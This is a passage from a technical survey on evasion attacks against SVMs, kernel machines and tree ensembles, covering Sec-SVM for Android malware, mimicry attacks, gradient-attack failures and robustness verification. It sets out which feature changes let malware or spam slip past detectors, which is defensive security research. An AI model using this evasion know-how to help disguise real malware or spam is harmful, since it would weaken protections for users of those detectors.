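The distance formula for a linear classifier shows more exactly which penalty to use. For a given score, the smallest attack distance grows as the dual norm of the weights shrinks, so the training penalty should be the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Russu, 2017) derives this rule for sparse and dense attacks. A sparse attack changes a few features and has a limited L1 size, so the defender should keep the largest weight small. A dense attack changes many features slightly and has a limited L2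 size, so the defender should keep the L2 norm of the weights small. The robust-optimisation theorem of Xu and colleagues leads to the same penalties, but the rule does not need the theorem's conditions, because the distance formula holds for every linear classifier.

The resulting SVMs all minimise $P(w) + C \sum_i \max(0,\, 1 - y_i f(x_i))$ and differ only in the penalty $P(w)$.

| SVM | Penalty $P(w)$ | Attacks it suits |
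|---|---|---|
| Standard | $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert_2^2$ | L2 |
| Infinity-norm | $\lVert w \rVert_\infty$ | L1 |
| 1-norm | $\lVert w \rVert_1$ | L-infinity |
| Octagonal | $(1-\rho)\lVert w \rVert_1 + \rho\lVert w \rVert_\infty$ | L1, while keeping some weights at zero |

The infinity-norm SVM is no harder to train than the standard one. It can be written as a linear program in which a new variable $t$ replaces $\lVert w \rVert_\infty$, each feature $j$ has the constraint $-t \le w_j \le t$, and the objective is to minimise $t$ plus the hinge losses.

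The infinity norm depends only on the largest absolute weight. Once one feature has a weight of 0.2, raising all the others to 0.2 adds nothing to the penalty, so training makes full use of any feature that reduces the loss. Under the L1 norm, a unit of weight adds the same penalty on any feature, so training concentrates weight on the few features that reduce the loss most. The squared L2 penalty falls between these because it increases more when weight is added to a feature that already has a lot.

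As an example, the table compares methods trained on one positive point at (3, 2, 1) and one negative point at (−3, −2, −1), with $C = 1$. All three features indicate the right label, the first most strongly. Each method gives the two points scores of 1 and −1, so the attack distances differ only because the weights differ. The averaged classifier combines three standard SVMs, each trained on two of the three features.

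| Method | Weights | L1 distance | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm SVM | (0.33, 0, 0) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Standard SVM | (0.21, 0.14, 0.07) | 4.67 | 3.74 | 2.33 |
| Averaged SVMs | (0.18, 0.18, 0.10) | 5.42 | 3.64 | 2.17 |
| Octagonal SVM, $\rho = 0.5$ | (0.20, 0.20, 0) | 5.00 | 3.54 | 2.50 |
| Infinity-norm SVM | (0.17, 0.17, 0.17) | 6.00 | 3.46 | 2.00 |

The standard, 1-norm and infinity-norm SVMs each have the largest distance under the measure that matches their penalty. A sparse attacker must make twice as large a change to evade the infinity-norm SVM as to evade the 1-norm SVM, but an L-infinity attacker needs a change only two-thirds as large. Averaging gives distances closer to the infinity-norm SVM's than to the standard SVM's, which supports Kolcz and Teo's intuition for the attackers they had in mind. The choice of SVM matters much less here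 against a dense attacker, with L2 distances between 3.00 and 3.74.

### Tests on digits and spam

*Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* (Russu, Demontis and colleagues, 2016) tested linear SVMs as well as kernel methods. Russu's thesis describes the linear experiments in detail. One task was to distinguish handwritten 9s, treated as malicious, from 8s, with 500 images of each. The other was spam filtering, with 2,500 spam messages and 2,500 legitimate ones. Russu trained on half of each data set, tested on the other half, and averaged the results over five repetitions. He chose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, trading off the detection rate on unaltered data against the detection rate under simulated attack, both at a false-positive rate of 1%.

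The infinity-norm SVM was much harder to evade with sparse attacks, and the standard SVM was much harder to evade with dense ones. For example, on one image of a 9, a sparse attack with a total change of 3,000 grey levels, equivalent to switching about twelve pixels from black to white, lowered the standard SVM's score to −0.22, so the attack succeeded. The infinity-norm SVM's score was still 0.11. After a dense attack with an L2 size of 250, the scores were 0.21 for the standard SVM and −0.16 for the infinity-norm SVM.

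Russu and colleagues also tried making errors on malicious inputs more expensive than errors on legitimate ones. The motivation was that only malicious inputs change at test time. An earlier result by Katsumata and Takeda had shown that an SVM can allow for larger perturbations in one class by changing the cost of errors in that class. Writing $h_i$ for the hinge loss on point $i$, the standard SVM becomes

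$$\min_{w,\,b} \;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert_2^2 + C_+ \sum_{i:\, y_i = +1} h_i + C_- \sum_{i:\, y_i = -1} h_i,$$

and the infinity-norm SVM changes in the same way.

The 2016 abstract presents both the choice of penalty and the unequal costs as ways to drastically improve a linear classifier's security, which seems too strong for the costs. The thesis attributes the main improvement to the penalty and only a slight one to the costs, because it was difficult to gain security while keeping false positives at 1%. This is to be expected, since unequal costs mostly push the boundary away from the malicious points, so the filter also flags more legitimate mail. If the operator then adjusts the threshold to bring false positives back to 1%, the shift disappears, and only a change in the direction of $w$ can still help.

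### Sparse weights or even weights

Evenly spread weights have a practical drawback because nearly every feature ends up with a nonzero weight. This uses memory and processing time on a phone or embedded device, and it makes decisions hard to explain because they rest on hundreds of small weights. The 1-norm SVM solves this problem but has the wrong penalty for sparse attacks. Demontis and colleagues proposed the octagonal penalty as a compromise. In two dimensions, the weights with a penalty of 1 form an octagon, which gives the penalty its name.

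The constant $\rho$, between 0 and 1, controls the compromise. Raising the single largest weight by one unit adds 1 to the penalty, while raising any smaller weight by the same amount adds only $1 - \rho$. When $\rho$ is close to 1, raising the smaller weights adds almost nothing, so they tend to rise to the level of the largest, as in the infinity-norm SVM. When $\rho$ is close to 0, raising them adds nearly as much as raising the largest, and most of them stay at zero. In the three-feature example with $\rho = 0.5$, the second feature was useful enough to justify the added penalty, but the third was not.

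Demontis and colleagues compared five SVMs on spam and on malicious PDF files. One was an elastic-net SVM, whose penalty $(1-\lambda)\lVert w \rVert_1 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert_2^2$ mixes the L1 and L2 penalties. The spam came from the TREC 2007 collection of about 75,000 emails. Each of its 200 features recorded whether a particular word appeared, and the attacker could add or remove words. The PDF data had about 5,500 legitimate and 6,000 malicious files, and its 114 features counted keywords linked to actions such as opening another document. Removing a keyword can break a malicious file, so here the attacker could only add keywords, up to the highest count seen in training.

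From each collection, they drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious examples at random and used half for training and half for testing, five times over. They measured sparsity as the share of weights equal to zero, and evenness as

$$E = \frac{\lVert w \rVert_1}{n \, \lVert w \rVert_\infty},$$

where $n$ is the number of features. $E$ is 1 when all the weights have the same absolute value and $1/n$ when only one of them is nonzero. To choose the constants of each SVM, they maximised accuracy (the area under the ROC curve) plus small bonuses for evenness and sparsity. The bonus for evenness was twice as large on spam as on PDF files. Russu's thesis gives the resulting percentages.

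| SVM | PDF: zero weights | PDF: evenness | Spam: zero weights | Spam: evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 47 | 0 | 37 |
| Infinity-norm | 0 | 100 | 4 | 96 |
| 1-norm | 91 | 2 | 86 | 4 |
| Elastic-net | 55 | 13 | 67 | 6 |
| Octagonal | 69 | 29 | 12 | 88 |

On both tasks, the detection rate of the infinity-norm SVM fell most slowly as the attacker changed more features. Demontis and colleagues describe the octagonal SVM as reasonably secure with much sparser weights. The table supports this for PDF files, where the octagonal SVM used only about 35 of the 114 features. The description fits spam poorly, because there it still used about 176 of the 200 words and was close to an infinity-norm SVM. Only the PDF task therefore shows a real compromise between security and sparsity, and its training set had only 500 files. Against dense attacks, Demontis and colleagues recommend the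 standard SVM, or the elastic-net SVM if sparse weights are essential.

The PDF results also show that evenness is a flawed measure of security. The octagonal SVM was harder to evade than the standard SVM even though its weights were less even ($E$ was 29%, against 47%). Demontis and colleagues explain that their attacker could only add keywords, while $E$ covers every kind of change. Adding a keyword lowers the score only if its weight is negative, so large positive weights do not help this attacker, but they still affect $E$.

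*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) objects more broadly that evenness depends only on the weights and ignores the distribution of the data. For example, a word with a large negative weight doesn't help a spammer whose message already contains it. The paper's method selects a spam filter's features both for accuracy and for the average number of words a spammer would have to change to evade it. With 100, 200, 300 or 400 features, this forced the spammer to change more words than selecting for accuracy alone did, with no significant loss of accuracy on unaltered mail.

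Evidence from Android malware detectors supports the same conclusion. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) examined four linear classifiers and an SVM with an RBF kernel. They measured how evenly each classifier's decisions depended on the features. The plain gradient, which for a linear classifier is the weight vector, did not reliably indicate robustness. When they multiplied the gradient by the input, so that only features present in the app counted, evenness correlated strongly with robustness. Evenly distributed weights are a useful aim in training, but the smallest attack distance is a better measure of the resulting robustness.

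### Sec-SVM and Android malware

The largest test of the infinity-norm idea used Drebin, an Android malware detector that runs on the phone and classifies apps with a linear SVM. Drebin looks for particular strings in an app's compiled code and in its manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. Each feature is 1 if its string is present and 0 if not. Adding a feature is fairly safe for a malware author, who can request a permission that the app never uses or insert code that never runs. Removing one is much harder because the malware may stop working.

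Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, kept the standard SVM objective but, in what they called Sec-SVM, put a lower and an upper bound on every weight:

$$w_k^{\text{lb}} \le w_k \le w_k^{\text{ub}} \quad \text{for every } k.$$

If the bounds are $-u$ and $u$ for all features, the constraint is $\lVert w \rVert_\infty \le u$, and it acts much like an added infinity-norm penalty. They preferred separate bounds because a designer can then allow larger weights on features that are hard to manipulate. Training uses stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from a few examples at a time. The only added step is to move any weight outside its bounds to the nearest bound after each update. Training this way is practical for large data sets.

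With binary features, the infinity norm is only an approximate measure of what the attacker can do. The attacker cannot spend the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight, because each feature can change only once. If $|w_{(1)}|, |w_{(2)}|, \dots$ are the absolute weights in descending order, then $K$ changes can lower the score by at most

$$|w_{(1)}| + |w_{(2)}| + \dots + |w_{(K)}| \;\le\; K \lVert w \rVert_\infty.$$

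The two sides are equal for one change but can differ greatly for several. The weights (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same infinity norm, yet three changes can lower the score by at most 1.2 with the uneven weights and by at most 3 with the even ones. A penalty on the sum of the $K$ largest absolute weights would suit an attacker who makes exactly $K$ changes. A defender rarely knows $K$ in advance, but bounding every weight limits the damage for any number of changes.

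The data contained 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. In each of ten runs, Demontis, Melis and colleagues drew 60,000 apps at random. They trained the detectors on half of these and gave the other half to simulated attackers who had to build a substitute classifier. The remaining apps formed the test set. Drebin extracts more than a million features from such data, and they kept the 10,000 whose frequency differed most between malicious and benign apps. They compared the standard SVM and Sec-SVM with an averaged classifier built from 50 SVMs, each trained on a random 80% of the apps and 50% of the features.

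The Sec-SVM paper did not use the option of separate bounds for each feature. All features shared one upper and one lower bound, each chosen by cross-validation from three values. The paper suggests that treating all features alike may be better in practice, since it can be very hard to tell which ones an attacker will find difficult to change.

On unaltered apps, the averaged classifier did best, detecting more than 96% of the malware at a 1% false-positive rate. The standard SVM came next, slightly ahead of Sec-SVM. The ranking changed when the attacker knew the weights. This attacker changed features in descending order of absolute weight, adding absent features with negative weights and, in one version of the attack, also removing positively weighted features from the code. The standard SVM's detection rate dropped to 60% after 2 changes, while Sec-SVM's took 15 changes to drop as far.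 These figures give a factor of 7.5, though the paper describes the improvement as "about *ten* times".

The largest absolute weight averaged about 2.5 for the standard SVM, 1 for the averaged classifier and 0.5 for Sec-SVM. A single change could therefore lower the standard SVM's score about five times as far as Sec-SVM's. This difference accounts for much of the improvement, although the number of changes needed also depends on the malware's initial score and on which features the attacker can change. The averaged classifier falls between the other two, as it did in the three-feature example.

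Sec-SVM also changed which modifications to malware worked best. One of the most frequent modifications against the standard SVM was to add the USE_CREDENTIALS permission, which only 0.05% of malware requests. The most frequent against Sec-SVM was to remove a call, found in 46% of malware, that reads the name of the phone's network operator. Cross-validation had selected a tighter bound for features typical of benign apps than for features typical of malware, so adding benign-looking features, the easy option for a malware author, achieved less than removing suspicious ones.

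Demontis, Melis and colleagues went further with a version of Sec-SVM that used only the manifest features, which an attacker cannot easily remove. This version detected significantly less malware even without an attack, so discarding the easily altered features reduced accuracy too much.

Changes that did not target the detector had little effect on any of the classifiers. The team tested the classifiers on about 10,500 apps produced by running malware through DexGuard, a commercial tool that disguises an app's code. At a false-positive rate of 1%, every classifier still detected at least 90% of these apps. A detector that works on malware disguised this way can still fail after two changes chosen to evade it.

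Melis and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Sec-SVM, later tested it on the Drebin data and on a newer collection of 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. They considered only attackers who add features. On both data sets, Sec-SVM again detected slightly less unaltered malware than the other classifiers and was particularly robust under attack. But the gain on a single app can be modest. One piece of malware from the Plankton family needed 31 added features to evade the RBF SVM and 39 to evade Sec-SVM, although Sec-SVM spread influence twice as evenly across features.

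All these targeted attacks altered feature vectors rather than working apps. Real attackers may need more effort, because each change has to leave the malware functional. Even so, Demontis, Melis and colleagues concede that Sec-SVM may perform unsatisfactorily against attackers who know the classifier or can train a good substitute. They recommend retraining often and varying the sources of training data, so that attackers' knowledge goes out of date.

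### When malware copies benign apps

Demontis, Melis and colleagues also describe a limit that no choice of penalty can overcome. They simulated a mimicry attack, in which the attacker knows the features and has a sample of apps but knows nothing about the learning algorithm. This attacker estimates the importance of each feature $k$ as

$$\hat{w}_k = p(x_k = 1 \mid \text{malware}) - p(x_k = 1 \mid \text{benign}),$$

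and starts with the features that differ most in frequency between the two classes. The attack adds features that are common in benign apps and, where possible, removes features that are common in malware.

For a given number of changes, mimicry was less effective than attacks that used the true weights. But after many changes, the malware's features had almost the same distribution as those of the benign apps, even though the attacker had not removed anything from the manifest. Demontis, Melis and colleagues conclude that no learning method can then separate the two classes with satisfactory accuracy. A classifier's output depends only on the features, so it must give the same label to a malicious and a benign app whose features are identical. If the two distributions matched exactly, a detector that flags 1% of benign apps would also flag only 1% of malware, whatever its weights.

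They attribute this weakness to the choice of features rather than to the learning algorithm, and they propose designing features that are harder to manipulate. Copying a benign app this closely is still difficult for a malware author. Inserting a call into code that actually runs requires careful handling of the program's registers, and a single mistake can make Android shut the app down.

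## What carries over to SVMs with nonlinear kernels

The rules for matching a penalty to an attacker work because a linear classifier's score changes at the same rate everywhere. This is not true of an SVM with a nonlinear kernel, which compares the input $x$ with the training points $x_i$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \, k(x, x_i) + b.$$

The kernel $k$ measures the similarity between two points, and training chooses the coefficients $\alpha_i \ge 0$. The most common kernel is the RBF, or Gaussian, kernel, $k(x, x_i) = \exp(-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert_2^2)$, which equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A larger $\gamma$ makes the kernel narrower.

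A kernel is an inner product, $k(x, x') = \phi(x) \cdot \phi(x')$, where $\phi$ maps inputs into another space, usually with many more dimensions. The classifier is linear in that kernel space, with weights $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \phi(x_i)$, and SVM training penalises $\lVert w \rVert_2^2$ as before. The formula for the distance to the boundary therefore still holds, but it gives the distance in kernel space, and the attacker can only change $x$. Most points in kernel space correspond to no input, so the attacker usually can't take the shortest route to the boundary.

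The kernel also stretches distances. With an RBF kernel, an input change of L2 size $r$ moves $\phi(x)$ by $\sqrt{2 - 2e^{-\gamma r^2}}$, which is at most $\sqrt{2\gamma}\, r$. The score can therefore change by at most $\sqrt{2\gamma}\,\lVert w \rVert_2$ per unit of input, and the smallest attack distance is at least

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\sqrt{2\gamma}\; \lVert w \rVert_2}.$$

This is a lower bound and can be very loose. For example, an SVM with a single feature might have two training points, a positive one at 1 and a negative one at −1, with $\alpha_i = 1$ and $b = 0$. The boundary is at 0 for every $\gamma$, so an input at 1.5 always has an attack distance of 1.5.

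| $\gamma$ | Score at 1.5 | Slope at 1.5 | Lower bound on attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 0.78 | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| 100 | $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$ | $-1.4 \times 10^{-9}$ | $7 \times 10^{-13}$ |

With a narrow kernel, the score can change quickly near the training points and is almost flat elsewhere. The bound therefore drops sharply, even though the classifier makes the same decisions in all three rows.

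### Choosing the kernel and enclosing the legitimate data

Xu and colleagues extended their robustness theorem to kernels by letting the adversary move points in kernel space. Russu objects that this helps little against evasion, which happens in input space. Changing one feature alters almost every kernel value, so an attack that is sparse in the input can become dense in kernel space, and the rule for matching norms no longer applies. He recommends the RBF kernel for dense attacks and a Laplacian kernel, $\exp(-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert_1)$, for sparse ones.

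He supports this advice with an upper bound on how far an attack can lower the score, but the bound does not hold in general. Suppose the only training point is a legitimate one with a coefficient of −1, and the attacker moves a distant malicious input onto it. The score drops by almost 1, even though the bound is 0. The advice is plausible, but it is a heuristic.

His argument about enclosing the legitimate data is sounder. Far from all the training points, every kernel value is close to 0 and the score is close to $b$. If positive scores mean "malicious" and $b$ is negative, an attacker can evade the classifier by moving far enough from known malware, without imitating legitimate data. If $b$ is positive, the classifier labels distant inputs malicious, so the attacker has to make the malware resemble legitimate data.

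Russu tested two ways of shaping the boundary to this end on malicious PDF files, with 5,000 files for training and 5,000 for testing. One penalised errors on the two classes differently, and the other gave each class its own $\gamma$. Under sparse attack, both detected more malware than a plain SVM with a Laplacian kernel, and unequal penalties worked better. Unequal penalties had barely helped linear classifiers, where they mostly shift the boundary, but with a kernel they can also change its shape. All three SVMs used the Laplacian kernel, so the experiment does not test the advice on which kernel to choose.

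### When a gradient attack goes the wrong way

Russu also recommends a smaller $\gamma$, because it makes the score smoother. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, seem to have found the opposite. They attacked RBF SVMs by moving the input up to 30 times in the direction that lowers its score fastest. Attempts to make a handwritten 1 pass as a 2 succeeded every time at $\gamma = 0.05$, 36% of the time at 0.125 and 1.5% of the time at 0.5. Accuracy on unaltered digits stayed above 98%. The same attack always succeeded against linear SVMs.

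The one-feature example shows how such an attack can fail. At $\gamma = 0.1$ the slope at 1.5 is positive, so the attack lowers the score by moving left, towards the boundary. At $\gamma = 1$ the slope is negative, so the attack moves right, away from both the positive training point and the boundary, and the score shrinks towards 0 without becoming negative. The direction reverses at $\gamma = \ln 5 / 6 \approx 0.27$. Han and Rubinstein derived a similar threshold for two support vectors (training points with nonzero coefficients). They also found that the attack worked best when support vectors of opposite classes were close together relative to the kernel's width.

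A ten-class classifier computes a score for each class, and their second attack lowers the ratio of the highest score to the second highest, which pushes the input towards another class as well as away from its own. On ten-class SVMs with $\gamma = 0.5$, the success rate rose from about 24% to 100%, and it was 100% at every $\gamma$ they tried between 0.01 and 10. The average L1 change was about 18, compared with about 20 for linear SVMs. The apparent robustness of these models came entirely from the first attack's failure. On a second set of digits, the success rate rose only from 38% to 71%.

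The ratio attack cannot work with two classes, because the two scores are negatives of each other and their ratio is constant. The two-class results therefore remain untested against a better attack. Han and Rubinstein avoid claiming that a larger $\gamma$ makes a model robust, although they recommend "carefully reduced kernel smoothness" in their abstract as protection against gradient attacks.

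### Kernel machines against neural networks

The broadest comparison is in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, by Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026). They trained kernel classifiers with the hinge loss (an SVM), the logistic loss and the squared error. They used the Gaussian kernel and a Laplacian kernel that, unlike Russu's, depends on L2 distance. They compared these classifiers with fully connected networks and two convolutional networks, the small LeNet and the much larger WideResNet. The main data sets were FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits).

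They attacked each model with 100 steps of projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient of the loss and keeps the change within the budget. They also ran one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard test suite, and counted whichever result was worse for the model. The table gives percent accuracy under projected gradient descent, for L-infinity budgets on pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

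| Classifier | Fashion, no attack | Fashion, 8/255 | Fashion, 20/255 | KMNIST, no attack | KMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
| Laplacian, logistic loss | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 |

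On FashionMNIST, Yadav and colleagues report that kernel classifiers lead normally trained networks by up to 40 percentage points with ten classes and 70 with two. The larger figure comes from telling T-shirts from bags at a budget of 20/255, where a Gaussian kernel with logistic loss beat a fully connected network by 70.3 points. On KMNIST, however, both convolutional networks are ahead at 8/255, and the Gaussian SVM still trails LeNet at 20/255. These results don't support the general claim that kernel machines are more robust.

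Some kernel classifiers beat networks trained on adversarial examples. On KMNIST, with a perturbation budget of 40/255, the Gaussian kernel with logistic loss kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet. However, the LeNet had been trained for a budget of only 16/255.

The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. On CIFAR-10 photographs, kernel machines led fully connected networks by at most 4 points in four of five two-class tasks. On tabular data, which is closer to most security applications, a kernel method was the most robust on phishing and bank-marketing records, but a fully connected network was clearly the most robust on the Adult census data. Yadav and colleagues did not test tree ensembles.

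### Are the gradients misleading?

Given Han and Rubinstein's results, any gradient attack on a kernel machine needs a second check. Yadav and colleagues used SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient by querying the model at slightly shifted inputs. If SPSA does more damage than an attack with the true gradient, the true gradient is probably misleading.

SPSA reduced the accuracy of the SVMs and the other full kernel machines less than the gradient attack did. The Laplacian SVM's accuracy on FashionMNIST at 8/255 was 82.9% under SPSA and 69.1% under the gradient attack. But SPSA showed that one family of models, which approximate the Laplacian kernel with random features to save computation, was less robust than the gradient attack had suggested. One of these models scored 84.6% on KMNIST at 8/255 under the gradient attack and only 30.1% under SPSA.

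This is useful evidence, but SPSA also follows the local slope. In the one-feature example with $\gamma = 1$, it would move right, as the gradient attack does. Yadav and colleagues cite Han and Rubinstein for the finding that less smooth kernels are harder to attack. They did not try the ratio attack, which overturned much of that finding, or AutoAttack's random search, which doesn't use gradients.

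The worry is limited for the SVMs, since the gradient attack reduced the Gaussian SVM's accuracy to zero on FashionMNIST at 55/255 and almost to zero on KMNIST. The 73.4% figure for the Gaussian kernel with logistic loss most needs checking with another attack. The SPSA results for that classifier cover FashionMNIST and QMNIST, but not KMNIST.

Yadav and colleagues also estimated the smallest attack distance for individual images by repeating the attack at different budgets until they located the boundary. For the median KMNIST image, this distance was nearly twice as large for a kernel classifier with logistic loss as for the adversarially trained networks. The attacks were best-effort, so the true distances may be smaller.

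### Adversarial training with a kernel

For a linear classifier, the worst-case loss has an exact formula. For a kernel classifier it has none, because the slope $\nabla f(x)$ varies from point to point. Yadav and colleagues approximate the score near each training point by a straight line and then bound the added loss. For two classes, the logistic loss and an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$, training minimises

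$$\sum_i \Bigl[ \ln\bigl(1 + e^{-y_i f(x_i)}\bigr) + \varepsilon \lVert \nabla f(x_i) \rVert_1 \Bigr] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2} \lVert f \rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert f \rVert$ is the kernel-space norm. The new middle term penalises steep slopes at the training points. This penalty, unlike the norm in kernel space, applies directly to input changes.

If $f$ is linear, its slope is $w$ everywhere, and the new term becomes $m\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$ for $m$ training points. This is the ordinary regularisation penalty, which sits outside the loss and so counts even points that are already safe. The approximation is therefore too conservative in the same way as plain regularisation, and its straight-line estimate is accurate only for small budgets.

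The method needs a smooth kernel, so it works with the Gaussian but not the Laplacian. The training problem is convex with two classes but not with ten, and training took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds for the ordinary version. On KMNIST, the resulting classifier was 88.4% accurate on unaltered images and 82.4% at a perturbation budget of 20/255, far above every model in the table at that budget. But a penalty on slopes may also create flat regions where gradient attacks stall. This model used a kernel width equivalent to $\gamma = 0.125$, within the range where Han and Rubinstein's first attack often failed on digits, so the 82.4% figure may overstate its robustness.

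### Why earlier work found kernel SVMs fragile

Biggio and colleagues reported that SVMs with linear and nonlinear kernels were both vulnerable to evasion on digits and PDF malware. Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, concluded that kernel classifiers and neural networks are "non-robust in similar ways". By contrast, in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (2020), RBF SVMs consistently learned a robust classifier from artificial images for which the best possible classifier was known to be robust. Convolutional networks trained on the same images learned a vulnerable classifier.

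Yadav and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Wang to the choice of kernel and its tuning. Wang tested linear and Gaussian kernels, while Yadav and colleagues also tested the Laplacian and tuned the Gaussian. Their results partly support this explanation. On FashionMNIST, with perturbations of 20/255, the Laplacian SVM's accuracy was four times the Gaussian SVM's. A narrower Laplacian kernel generally improved accuracy under strong attacks but reduced it somewhat on unaltered images, while the best width for the Gaussian depended on the data set. The strength of the norm penalty made little difference until it was very large, as one would expect if distances in kernel space are only weakly related to distances between inputs.

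Whether a classifier counts as robust also depends on the standard used. A Laplacian SVM whose accuracy falls from 90% to 35% is much more robust than a network whose accuracy falls to zero, but a malware analyst would call both fragile.

### What verification can prove

Proving robustness avoids relying on test attacks that may be too weak. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) applies abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a computation on whole sets of values. With intervals, the simplest such sets, the verifier replaces each feature with the range an attacker can reach, computes a range for every kernel value, and adds these up to get a range that must contain the score. If the whole range is positive, no attack within the budget can make the score negative.

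In the one-feature example with $\gamma = 1$, a budget of 0.8 lets the attacker move the input from 1.5 to anywhere between 0.7 and 2.3. The positive training point then adds at least 0.18 to the score and the negative one subtracts at most 0.06, so the score stays above 0.12 and the decision is provably safe. With a budget of 1.2, the input can range from 0.3 to 2.7. The positive point then adds at least 0.06 and the negative one subtracts at most 0.18, so the lower bound on the score is negative and the proof fails.

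No attack exists at that budget, because the boundary is 1.5 away. The interval calculation combines the positive term at 2.7 with the negative term at 0.3, although the input cannot be in both places at once. It can prove safety here for any budget below 1, which is much larger than the 0.39 from the kernel-space norm but still less than the true distance of 1.5. With hundreds of features and support vectors, these underestimates can add up, so a failed proof does not mean that an attack exists.

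*Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) derives a bound differently, using the dual of the attacker's problem of minimising the score. Every solution to the dual gives a lower bound on that minimum, and a positive bound again proves safety. Yadav and colleagues offer no such proofs for their models. They consider certification difficult for kernel machines because the decision boundaries are not convex.

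## Finding the smallest attack on a tree ensemble exactly

A solver can find the smallest attack distance for a tree ensemble exactly, because the ensemble's score takes only finitely many values, and each holds over regions with a simple shape. For a kernel SVM, verifiers can usually only bound this distance, even though a tree ensemble looks harder because its score jumps at every threshold.

### Flat regions and boxes

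Gradient attacks fail on trees because the score is flat between thresholds. In the toy tree from the introduction to tree ensembles, for example, the score of the input (0, 3) stays at −2 for every value of $x_0$ below 1.

This is why the XGBoost detector of phishing web addresses in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* seemed robust to ZOO but not to a random search. ZOO estimates the slope of the loss by changing each feature slightly and comparing the losses. It left the detector's accuracy at 0.98, averaged over budgets of up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, and running it for 200 steps instead of 20 made no difference. The random search reduced the average to 0.36.

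A better approach starts from the regions where the score is constant. Each test on the way down a tree restricts one feature to one side of a threshold, so the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019, *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*). In the toy tree, the box for the leaf with value +1 contains every input with $1 \le x_0 < 2$, whatever the value of $x_1$. To find the nearest input in a box, the attacker moves each feature that is outside the box's range to the nearest edge and leaves the others unchanged. This gives the smallest change under all four distances. For a single tree, an attacker can repeat the calculation for every leaf with the opposite label and keep the smallest change, which takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

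In an ensemble, an input reaches one leaf in every tree. The score is constant wherever the boxes of those leaves overlap, and the overlap is also a box. Some combinations of leaves are impossible because their boxes do not overlap. The two-tree ensemble from the same introduction has 4 × 2 = 8 combinations, of which 7 are possible. The eighth is impossible because $x_1$ would have to be below 1 for the first tree and at least 2.5 for the second.

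The search is therefore finite, but it can be enormous. With 1,000 trees of 16 leaves each, there are $16^{1000}$ combinations, or about $10^{1204}$, before removing the impossible ones. For $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features, Chen and colleagues show that exact verification takes at most

$$\min\{\,O(n^K),\; O((2Kn)^d)\,\}$$

steps. The second bound is manageable when the data have only a few features, but a small greyscale image has 784.

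### Why evasion is NP-complete

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that evading a tree ensemble is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and every problem in NP can be converted quickly into any NP-complete problem. A fast method that worked for every ensemble would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Kantchelian and colleagues turn a formula with $m$ clauses into an ensemble of $m$ trees, with one feature for each variable. A feature above 0.5 stands for "true", and any other value stands for "false". Each tree tests the three variables of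 its clause in turn. For the clause "$x_0$ or not $x_1$ or $x_2$" in a formula with 13 clauses, the tree is:

```
x0 > 0.5 ?
  yes:  +1
  no:   x1 > 0.5 ?
          no:   +1
          yes:  x2 > 0.5 ?
                  yes:  +1
                  no:   -13
```

Only one path makes the clause false, and it ends in a leaf with value $-m$. Every other leaf has value $+1$.

1. If an assignment satisfies every clause, each tree outputs +1 and the score is $m$.
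2. If an assignment violates at least one clause, at least one tree outputs $-m$. The other trees add at most $m - 1$, so the score is at most −1.
3. Some input therefore has a positive score exactly when the formula has a solution.
4. Checking a proposed input is quick, since it only has to pass through each tree once. Deciding whether any input has a positive score is therefore in NP, and by step 3 it is NP-complete.

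An algorithm for evasion would answer this question too. It can start from any input to the ensemble. If that input's score is positive, the formula has a solution. Otherwise, the algorithm looks for the nearest input with a positive score, which it finds only if a solution exists. The argument doesn't depend on how distance is measured, so the problem is equally hard for L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity attackers.

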